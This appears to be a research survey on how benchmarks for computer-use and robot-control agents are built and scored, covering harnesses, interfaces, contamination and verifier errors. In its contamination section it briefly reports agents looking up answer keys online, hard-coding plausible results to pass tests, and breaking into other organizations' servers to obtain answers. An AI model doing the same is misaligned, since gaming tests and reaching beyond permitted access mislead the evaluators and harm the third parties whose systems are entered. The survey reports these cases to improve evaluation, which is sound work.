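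The models worked in programming harnesses and moved the robot by writing and running code, rather than acting as computer-use agents. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The test is therefore evidence of what leading models can do with a robot, but not of whether skill with a screen and mouse carries over.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Four tasks accounted for 40 of Astra's successes. It succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without moving any packages. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

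The models struggled mostly with grasping. They got no laundry into the washing machine and only five dishes onto the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. None of Aggarwal and Welleck's four competitions involved grasping, so their agent was not tested on the skill these models struggled with most.

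Other tests have found a similar divide. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of specialized models including π0.5. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that, on individual tasks, Astra did very well when the difficulty lay in knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, and might not have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more tasks that required them. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that general-purpose agents are good enough for tasks where planning is the main difficulty.

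The robot's body can make as much difference as the task. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark from November 2026, has 16 complete jobs set in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them when it could steer free-floating grippers and a movable camera. When the models had to control a simulated robot with two arms and a limited range of movement, none of the nine models finished a single job. Success with the grippers shows that a model can plan a job, but the program removes much of the difficulty of carrying it out.

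Better control software can improve results without any change to the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls. With new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Ten attempts are few, but a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time if the controls had no effect.

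Berman and colleagues found that models' performance also depended on the controls across a wider range of robots. When models had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, they completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when a specialist model handled the movements. These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which seems good at specifying gripper positions directly, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

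Berman and colleagues also included TwinFlipper, a task they invented so that no model could have seen it in training. The model controls a set of pinball flippers and tries to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. Controlled bounces work better than the obvious strategy of hitting the ball as hard as possible. On this task and a pendulum-balancing one, older and newer models did about equally well on their first attempts, except that Claude Mythos Preview started stronger on the pendulum. The newer models improved much more on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong. A test that allows only one attempt would miss most of this improvement, while Artificial Analysis' five practice episodes give a model some chance to show it.

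However, practice does not make a model think faster. The programs in Aggarwal and Welleck's study finish one operation before starting the next, and nothing in the scene moves while the agent is deciding. Berman and colleagues likewise paused their simulator between the model's commands. They estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands per second, whereas the models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, even without extended reasoning. The delay matters much less for a robot arm fixed to a table, because the arm will not fall over between commands.

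## Comparisons that separate the model from its harness and interface

Robocurve's bottle experiment kept the same model and changed only the controls. Other researchers have run similar experiments with ordinary software, holding the task, model and verifier fixed while changing one other part, such as the harness or the way the agent operates the program. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, the cause lies outside the model. This matters for tests of unfamiliar tasks because the effect of a helpful harness or an awkward interface can be mistaken for a difference in how well the model adapts.

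### MacAgentBench

Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MacAgentBench*, tested 16 models on 676 tasks in 25 applications on Apple's macOS. They assembled 169 basic tasks, such as creating a weekly calendar event, by adapting some from an earlier benchmark and writing the rest. They then made four versions of each with different names, dates and wording. Scripts check the resulting files and settings. The agents worked in up to three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps per task:

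- In the screen-only harness, the model sees a screenshot and replies with code that moves the mouse and presses keys.
- AgentS3 also lets the model run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs. It divides the work among several modules, including one that reviews progress.
- OpenClaw, an agent program that people leave running on their Macs, adds memory, web search and more than 50 ready-made recipes, which it calls skills.

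Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of the tasks in the screen-only harness and 73.7% in OpenClaw, the best result in the study. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in the screen-only harness, 58.4%, but reached only 60.7% in OpenClaw.

A recipe can remove most of the work. One task is to create a reminder called "Dentist follow-up" for 9:30 on a certain day. With a mouse, the agent has to find the right buttons and fields in the Reminders app. In OpenClaw it can proceed as follows:

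1. The system prompt gives a short description of every recipe, including one for Reminders.
2. The agent recognizes that this recipe fits and opens its file.
3. The file explains a command-line program for adding and editing reminders, and the agent runs it with the title and date.

Fu and colleagues measured how much the recipes helped by comparing tasks that a recipe covered with tasks that none covered. They left out tasks with ambiguous coverage.

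| Model and tasks | Screen only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, recipe available | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no recipe | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, recipe available | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no recipe | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, recipe available | 50.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no recipe | 13.8% | 37.5% | 43.1% |

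Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its recipes. GPT-5.4's results fit this conclusion well, since OpenClaw raised its score by ten points on tasks with a recipe and lowered it by twelve on tasks without one. Claude's results fit only partly. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw lost its lead over AgentS3, but Claude still scored 29 points higher in OpenClaw than with the screen alone, nearly as large a gain as the 33 points on tasks with a recipe. Most of Claude's improvement must therefore have come from something other than recipes, probably the ability to run commands and scripts.

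The tasks without recipes were also harder in themselves. AgentS3 has no recipes, yet Claude's score there fell from 84.3% to 48.8%. Comparing the two harnesses on both groups of tasks removes this difference in difficulty:

value of recipes ≈ (89.4 − 84.3) − (45.6 − 48.8) ≈ 8 points.

The same calculation gives about 13 points for GPT-5.4. It assumes that the other differences between OpenClaw and AgentS3 matter equally in both groups, which may not be true.

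The choice of applications probably makes the recipes look more useful than they are. At least 15 of the 25 applications have a matching recipe in the standard OpenClaw download, and several of them, such as GifGrep and SongSee, are specialized command-line tools. Someone who uses a Mac mainly for spreadsheets and presentations would find fewer recipes that apply.

For unfamiliar tasks, the lower row of each pair matters more, because a newly released program has no recipe. In Chollet's terms, a recipe is knowledge that the developer supplied. A recipe that the agent writes for itself while exploring a new program, as in OSExpert, is much better evidence that the agent can learn.

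The screen-only scores may also reflect the harness. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini received the same prompt, which asked for Python code, whereas the specialized computer-use models received prompts in the formats they had been trained on. On tasks involving several applications, Claude and Gemini passed none of the checks on system settings, while GPT-5.4 passed 90%. Because two strong models scored exactly zero, the cause is probably a specific obstacle in the harness rather than a general weakness with screens. If so, Claude's score of 39.2% understates what it could do with a mouse and keyboard.

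A model can score high without running commands. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 69.2% on the same 676 tasks for a model that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Its tasks ran on physical Mac minis, while Fu and colleagues used virtual machines with 4 GB of memory, so the hardware may explain some of the model's lead over GPT-5.4.

### Is avoiding the screen cheating?

OSWorld also lets agents avoid much of the graphical interface. Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of its tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands, and that a further 30% can rely heavily on Python scripts. It even found models downloading software packages to edit spreadsheets. An agent that completed all of these tasks would need only about three quarters of the others to reach 86%, the score of Claude Fable 5 in August 2026:

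0.45 + 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.86.

One view is that OSWorld is flawed because agents can complete some tasks through scripts, while people read its scores as a measure of skill with graphical interfaces. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that this skill matters in its own right. Much software can't be used through a text interface, and the survey cites a 2018 source for the estimate that 60–80% of business workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces. The screen also carries information that a text interface may leave out, such as a grayed-out button or a warning in red. An agent that has succeeded mostly through scripts may fail in a program that doesn't allow them.

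The opposing view is that people want the spreadsheet corrected and rarely care how. Commands are often faster than using the screen. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark with 343 tasks suited to both methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds with commands and 622 with the screen. Fu and colleagues let agents interact with the Mac however they chose, because real agents combine several methods.

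Both views are reasonable, depending on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators should allow scripts if they want to know whether an agent can do a job, but if they want to know whether it can learn a new interface, they should block scripts or at least count the successes that relied on them separately. Otherwise a task in an unfamiliar image editor may turn into a task in Python, which language models already know well. Discovering that an unfamiliar program accepts commands, and then learning them, would still be a kind of adaptation, but evaluators should score it separately.

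### The same tasks by screen and by command

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared graphical and command-line control in *GUI vs. CLI*, using 440 tasks in 18 applications. They kept each task's goal, starting state and verifier the same for both methods. They also rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, because directions such as "open the Tracks menu" would have favored agents using the screen. One group of agents could only look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. The other had to use commands from CLI-Anything, a project that creates command-line tools for desktop programs, and could inspect files but not edit them directly. The prompts set these limits, so they depended partly on the agents following instructions.

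| Model | Screen | Commands | Repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize the best result for each method, 59.1% with the screen and 48.2% with commands, but those results come from different models. For the three models that used both methods, the screen's advantage was larger, at 24 to 35 percentage points. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the interface, because the command agents worked inside coding harnesses.

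This is mostly because of the commands. Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the verifiers checked. After they had an AI agent repair the commands to cover every condition, GPT-5.5's score rose to 69.3%. The repairing agent could see what the verifiers required, so Zhou and colleagues rightly treat this score as a diagnosis of how much of the failure came from missing tools, not as a fair result for commands. The score doesn't show that anyone could build equally good commands for a new program without knowing the test.

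The better method also depended on the task. One task called for a four-page diagram with labeled shapes and connecting lines. The command agents created it directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished. In the Audacity sound editor, the screen agents added chapter labels with the ordinary menus, but the available commands could not reliably create them.

The choice of tasks can determine which interface performs better. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, and every command agent beat every screen agent. The best command agent also ran Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used small open models such as MAI-UI-8B, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the interface alone.

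In another experiment, more relevant to unfamiliar software, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 detailed directions for 176 screen tasks, including which menus to open and which dialogs to confirm. Its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, although its average time fell by 21%. Not knowing where to click evidently caused few of the failures in these programs. But many of the programs have been popular for years, so GPT-5.4 may already have known their menus. The directions might help much more in a program it had never encountered.

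### Changing only the software release

Differences between programs can matter as much as differences between screens and commands. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tested this by giving agents old and new releases of the same software. They kept the model, harness, time limit and verifier fixed, and confirmed that each of their 255 tasks was possible in every release. The agents wrote code that called each program's built-in functions, and never saw the screen.

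Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each worked with four releases of each of six programs. Both models did better with the newest release of every program than with the oldest. The largest gains came in QGIS, a mapping program, where the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 33% to 65% for Haiku and from 41% to 69% for DeepSeek.

In one example, the task was to color a map of countries by GDP, using intervals of equal width. In the old release, the agent had to define eleven classes itself through a long chain of poorly documented functions, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single function that creates all the classes from the interval width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.

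Wu and colleagues identify three properties of a program that help agents: the agent can find out what the program can do, the program's functions match what users want to achieve, and the agent can check the result. In a direct test of the third property, DeepSeek completed 72.3% of an expanded set of 368 tasks using commands generated by Wu and colleagues' software, but 60.3% when told not to use the commands for inspecting its work. The evidence on finding functions is mixed. Agents spent far fewer turns exploring in newer releases of Blender, a 3D modeling program, but DeepSeek spent 28% more in the newest release of the Writer word processor.

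Familiarity is another possible explanation, because a model's training may have covered one release better than another. Wu and colleagues found that supplying official documentation brought no consistent gain, which is some evidence against this explanation, though reading a manual is not the same as practice.

Changing the QGIS release moved scores by about 30 points with no change in the task, so an agent's low score in an obscure program may only mean that the program is awkward to use. Generated commands can also be awkward or incomplete. In the same expanded test, DeepSeek completed 68.5% of the tasks with the programs' own functions but only 17.4% with commands that Wu and colleagues generated using CLI-Anything. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures with the generated set.

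### A narrowing gap

Agents that used only the screen used to do much worse than agents that also had text tools. In an earlier study by Aggarwal and Welleck, summarized in Paper Notes' *Programming with Pixels*, agents did software engineering tasks in a code editor. They scored 22.9% using only the screen and 50.7% when they also had two text tools, one for editing files and one for running commands.

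Aggarwal and Welleck report that this gap has narrowed over successive generations of Claude. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through text interfaces. In their own comparison in the four vision competitions, the two interfaces came within four points of each other. That result is consistent with a narrowing gap, but it covers only one point in time.

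The gap has narrowed unevenly. On MacAgentBench, GPT-5.4 gained about two points from moving to OpenClaw while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 34, although both are from the same generation. Working from the screen can still be a large handicap for small models. Qwen3VL-8B completed 14.5% of the tasks with the screen alone and 28.6% in AgentS3. A small model tested on unfamiliar software will therefore probably fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to the software being new.

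### What to fix and what to report

A score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator holds the following conditions fixed, or at least reports them:

- What the agent observes, including whether it gets screenshots, a text description of the screen or both.
- Which actions it may take, and how many it may combine in one step. GameWorld allowed one command per step with either interface for this reason.
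- What it remembers. Aggarwal and Welleck give a usefully exact account: their harness kept all the text of the interaction and removed the oldest ten screenshots whenever there were twenty. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show how much such details can matter.
- Which tools it has, such as a terminal or web search, and whether the harness blocks forbidden ones or the prompt only discourages them.
- Which recipes it has, who wrote them, and whether the writer had seen the tasks or the verifier.
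- The limits on steps, time and money. Equal step limits are not equal budgets, because one command can do the work of many clicks. Claude averaged 27.1 steps and $0.98 per task with the screen alone, against 8.6 steps and $1.35 in OpenClaw.
- The software release, and the number of attempts behind each score.

The overall MacAgentBench results show what can happen when a comparison of models leaves out the harness:

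| Model | Screen only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |

With the screen alone, GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 19.2 points. In OpenClaw, it trails Claude by 13.0. No fixed bonus for a good harness could produce this reversal, because adding the same number to both scores would leave the order unchanged. The order changes when the difference between the models' gains exceeds the original lead:

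(73.7 − 39.2) − (60.7 − 58.4) = 32.2 > 19.2.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if each model always passed or failed all four versions of a task together, leaving only 169 independent results, the difference between two equally good models' scores would have a standard deviation of about five points.

Both rankings include many tasks that a recipe covers, so neither is correct for unfamiliar software. On the tasks without a recipe, Claude scores 48.8% with its best harness, GPT-5.4 scores 45.6% and Gemini scores 43.1%. Picking each model's best harness after the fact slightly inflates all three scores, but the large differences between the models have nearly disappeared.

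## Audits of task novelty and scoring

Even with the harness fixed, a score is evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks only if the tasks were new to the model and were scored correctly. Outsiders can rarely prove that a task was new, though several methods make novelty more likely. Scoring is easier to check, because anyone with a full recording of an attempt can compare it with the official result.

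### Ways to find or make new tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-3 test games private. This helps keep the individual games unfamiliar to models, but not the type of game. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for broken tasks or faulty verifiers.

Other researchers write tasks after a model's training has ended. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that uses known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to such flaws might have affected the results, so it built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may explain some of the drop, but the recent flaws may also be harder, and it is impossible to distinguish these explanations from the scores alone.

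*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly starts from 100 OSWorld tasks and develops each one through four further rounds. Five models attempt all 500 versions. Three of them are used in making the changes. The other two, GPT-5.5 and Qwen-3.7-Plus, are not, so their results help show whether a new round is harder in general or only for the models used to make it. However, the new tasks still take place in eight familiar OSWorld programs. The original round also uses OSWorld's own verifiers, while later rounds use a different kind, so a drop in scores after the original round could partly come from the change in grading.

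A program invented for the test cannot have appeared in earlier training data, but it may still be ordinary. In *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) had AI models write small web applications, such as a habit tracker and a checklist for camping gear, from 52 descriptions that OpenAI had published as coding examples. An experienced agent probably has little to discover in such programs, as with SoftwareGym's mail clients.

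Researchers can sometimes look up what an open model was trained on, but the records usually cover only the last stage of training, as they do for Lumine 2.

Using uncommon software is the easiest substitute for proving that a task is unfamiliar to a model. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, includes 117 tasks with less common applications, such as Archive Manager, and 79 on unusual Linux versions and desktop interfaces. It counts a task as complete if the agent achieved every part that human annotators considered possible.

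| Model | Less common applications | Unusual Linux systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.2% | 10.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unusual systems, so those tasks do not seem inherently much harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers have little commercial reason to train on such systems, which would explain why the open models did so badly on them. But software that few offices use may still be common in training data, since many unusual Linux desktops have years of public manuals and screenshots. The tasks also came from a published recipe for generating training data, so a model trained with that recipe would have practiced on very similar tasks.

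Researchers can combine these methods by testing a model on a private program written after the model's release for an unusual kind of work. Little in the model's training could have prepared it for such a program.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model has access to test tasks, answers or close copies, either in training or during the test. It can happen in training without any intent to cheat, because developers collect public instructions and reference files along with other data from the web. During a test, an agent with a browser can look up the answer.

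In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, and used AI to search some of the records for shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research, the agent found the benchmark's answer online, either in a copy of the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face or on a preprint server. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

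A harness can also leak answers. An example agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

Eight cases are too few to have changed the study's overall results much. But the models date from 2025, and more capable agents may be better at finding answers. Wang and colleagues mention a recent incident in which strong agents broke into other organizations' servers to get answer keys.

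Cutting off the internet prevents such lookups, and Dong and colleagues recommend it for tests that run on self-contained websites. When searching the web is part of the task, they instead advise researchers to date the tasks and log every source the agent consults, so that others can see where an answer came from.

Publishing a test gradually makes its tasks less novel, even if no agent ever looks up an answer. *OSWorld 2.0* released its 108 tasks, the websites they use and recordings of agents attempting them. Outsiders can therefore check the work, but developers can also train on the recordings or on similar tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers of open models use their benchmark as a target for improvement. That may well produce better models, but once developers have spent months working towards the benchmark, a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles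 unfamiliar tasks.

Dong and colleagues suggest replacing tasks on a regular schedule, as the benchmark Agents' Last Exam does. Scores from different years may then come from different tasks, so every result needs a version number.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

A new task is of little use if the verifier misjudges the result. For their July 2026 audit, mentioned earlier, Dong and colleagues selected 158 public recordings that five benchmarks had scored as failures, spreading the selection across different agents. They used eight to develop their labeling rules and put the other 150 through the following process:

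1. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately reviewed each recording, including the screenshots. They labeled it a genuine failure, valid work that the verifier had rejected, a broken task, or unclear.
2. Two groups of people labeled 104 of the recordings without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 on which the models had disagreed and 30 on which they had agreed.
3. The human labels decided those 104 cases, with a majority vote where the groups differed. For the other 46, the label that both models had chosen stood.
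4. Genuine failures then received a diagnosis of the earliest decisive mistake.

Of the 150 recordings, 16 (10.7%) showed valid work and seven (4.7%) showed broken tasks, so 23 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Another five recordings were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
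| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The benchmarks had different faults. WebArena often compares an answer with a fixed text, and an agent's correct list of five book recommendations from a forum was marked wrong. AssistantBench uses the live web, where one agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task was to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The OSWorld recordings came from the "Verified" edition, so some faults remained even after XLANG Lab's thorough repair.

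WorkArena checks the records in a business database, which may be more reliable. But 24 failures are too few to show that it makes no mistakes. If 12% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

The judgments were also difficult. Among the 104 recordings that everyone labeled, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for the Claude model to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Dong and colleagues had included every case on which the models disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably better. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified eight cases of rejected valid work instead of 14, and Claude identified six instead of ten. A benchmark that publishes only text records therefore makes its mistakes harder to find.

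The detailed diagnoses of the 122 genuine failures add to the earlier finding that poor planning and checking outweighed misplaced clicks. In 36 cases the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, in 20 it got stuck in a loop while planning, and in 18 it violated the instructions. Only nine failures came from clicking or selecting the wrong thing. Five came from a plan that relied on a feature the program did not have, a mistake one would expect more often in unfamiliar software.

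Software could flag the most common fault at almost no cost by looking for repeated actions between identical screenshots. Dong and colleagues haven't tested such a detector, and they note that it would need checking against human labels because a screen also stays the same while a page loads.

### Correcting a score for wrong verdicts

Let *p* be the recorded success rate, *f* the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and *g* the share of recorded successes that were really failures. Then

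corrected success rate = *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Take the best result on GauntletBench, 19.1%, and suppose that *f* is 10.7% and *g* is zero:

0.191 + 0.809 × 0.107 ≈ 0.278.

The success rate rises by nearly half, to 27.8%. This is only an illustration, because Dong and colleagues did not audit GauntletBench, and the share of rejected valid work ranged from zero to 21.7% across the benchmarks they did audit.

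Carrying the figure over is also a problem because *f* depends on the agent as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of valid work. Out of 100 tasks, an agent that completes 20 gets credit for 18, so two of its 82 recorded failures (2.4%) are mistaken. An agent that completes 90 gets credit for 81, so nine of its 19 recorded failures (47%) are mistaken. For the 27.8% to be right, GauntletBench's verifiers would have to reject 31% of all valid work. That seems high, so the true correction is probably smaller.

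Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so *g*, the share of recorded successes that were actually failures, remains unknown. It matters little at a recorded success rate of 19.1%, but a great deal for the leading scores on OSWorld. At a recorded success rate of 86%, correcting for an *f* (the share of recorded failures that were actually successes) of 10.7% would add only 1.5 percentage points, while correcting for a *g* of 10% would subtract 8.6.

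Verifiers probably count some failed attempts as successes. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a verifier that checked only the stops along the way would accept a driving route. Lin and colleagues describe a task to create a habit called "Meditate 5 min" and then view the habit chart. Their check looks only for the habit's name, so an agent that never opened the chart would pass.

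### Scoring each step

OSWorld-Pro divides its 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. People spent more than 5,000 hours labeling recorded attempts step by step. Wang and colleagues used these labels to test whether an AI model could do the labeling.

The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly judged whether a subgoal had been completed in 94.1% of cases, close to an independent human reviewer's 95.6%. It was much worse at recognizing whether a subgoal was possible, scoring 61.9 on a 100-point measure of agreement, compared with 91.6 for people. People judged subgoals impossible in 15.3% of cases and the model in only 5.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is often unclear whether an option is missing or just hidden in a menu the agent has not opened. This would be unclear more often in an unfamiliar program, so the judge may be least reliable on the programs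 where it would be most useful.

Detailed scoring can reveal behavior that a final verdict hides, such as the 59 steps Claude Opus 5 once spent on actions irrelevant to its goal. But a fixed list of subgoals may penalize an agent that finds another valid route. Dong and colleagues found a version of this fault in simpler verifiers. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept hundreds of screenshots in one request, so Wang and colleagues could not compare their judge with one from another company. They note that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself below four Claude models. This is reassuring but does not rule out bias, because another judge might have ranked it even lower.

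### Repeating each attempt

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5 attempt each OSWorld task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so for about 42% of the tasks, the result of a single attempt depended partly on chance.

Reliability here is the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. For eight successes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, this gives 56/120, or about 47%. The agent's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

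Unclear instructions caused part of the unreliability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used information from the verifiers to rewrite the instructions so that they specified what would count as success. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Many of its earlier failures may therefore have come from reasonable interpretations of a vague request. Cosmetic changes to the screen had a smaller effect, reducing the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7% and barely affecting Kimi 2.5.

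Repeating a task helps separate luck from ability, but it cannot correct a faulty verifier. An agent will fail a broken task ten times out of ten, and some of the 22% of tasks that GPT-5 never completed may be broken.

### Using agents as judges

A judge that can operate the program can gather more evidence than one that only reads a recording. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a computer-use agent takes over each story game where the player stopped to judge the player's progress. It might click on a notebook to see how many suspects the player has found. It usually checks a list of milestones in order and stops at the first one the player has not reached. In 300 attempts across 34 games, it agreed with human judges 94% of the time, though it was less reliable when it had to count several items at once.

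The researchers wrote the milestones in advance from complete walkthroughs of the games. The 94% therefore applies to a judge that is given milestones to check, in games that people have already solved. In a program that is new to everyone, the judge might make the same mistakes as the agent it is judging.

Lin and colleagues instead use agents to judge applications in their benchmark, AUI-Gym. GPT-5 proposed 30 tasks for each of 52 applications, and people removed the poor ones. During the test, GPT-5 reads the application's code and either writes a check for each task or declares the task impossible, which counts as a failure. A computer-use agent then attempts the tasks, and its failures guide a redesign of the application.

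In AUI-Gym, redesigning applications with less decoration, more contrast and simpler layouts substantially raised the agent's success rate, so a low score may be due to the application, the check or the agent.

### Success rate and partial score

*OSWorld 2.0* shows how much an agent's score depends on the choice of measure. Its tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The success rate counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score also gives credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks.

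When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best configuration was Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning and permission to combine several actions in one step. It completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If the completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to the partial score, the unfinished ones averaged about 43%.

Such a gap is expected in long tasks. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about 25% of its tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25).

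The later results of roughly 60% to 73% are partial scores. OpenAI labels Astra's 72.6% this way, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists all of its results under the same heading. Steel.dev, which also tracks published results, adds the success rate where one is available:

| Agent | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, at launch | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at launch | 18.2% | 48.9% |
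| GPT-5.5, at launch | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, run by Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, run by Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks only | not given | 72.6% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |

Comparing Astra's 72.6% with the 20.6% from the launch would greatly exaggerate the progress, because the two figures use different measures. Partial scores and success rates can also rank agents differently. At launch, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed clearly fewer tasks. Epoch AI avoids this confusion by charting the success rate and keeping the partial score separately.

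Even scores on the same measure may not be comparable. An August release of the benchmark changed the tasks and the grading, and Astra's result covers only the tasks that work without internet access. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score, 77.9%, with a success rate of 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Separate runs of one model can still produce similar scores. For Claude Opus 5, Steel.dev lists partial scores of 70.6% from Anthropic and 68.3% from Snorkel AI.

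A partial score on a test of unfamiliar software can also be misleading because an agent may earn most of its credit for familiar preliminaries, such as finding an email and downloading its attachment, and then fail as soon as it opens the new program. *OSWorld 2.0* reviewed the recordings of three models and labeled each difficulty "handled" if the agent had dealt with it, "blocked" if the difficulty had caused the failure, and "untested" if the agent had never reached it or had found a way around it. In a test of unfamiliar software, the same labels would show whether a low score came from the new program or from an earlier problem.

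## What the scores say about wider capabilities

When an agent completes a new task and the verifier judges it correctly, the result is direct evidence about that task only. People nevertheless use scores on computer-use tests to support three broader claims, often without distinguishing them:

- A high score predicts success on other computer tasks. To check this, researchers need to give the same agents tasks that someone else chose, and see whether the ranking and the success rates hold up.
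- A high score predicts success at real work. The evidence for this has to come from jobs that clients wanted done, judged by a client's standards.
- A high score reflects a general ability to learn. This claim needs the most evidence, because a model can know a great deal and still learn slowly. Researchers would have to show that high-scoring models also master things far from their training, and do so with little practice.

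### Tasks that users made up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, compared agents on tasks from ordinary users. The team includes the lead author of OSWorld. A comparison works as follows:

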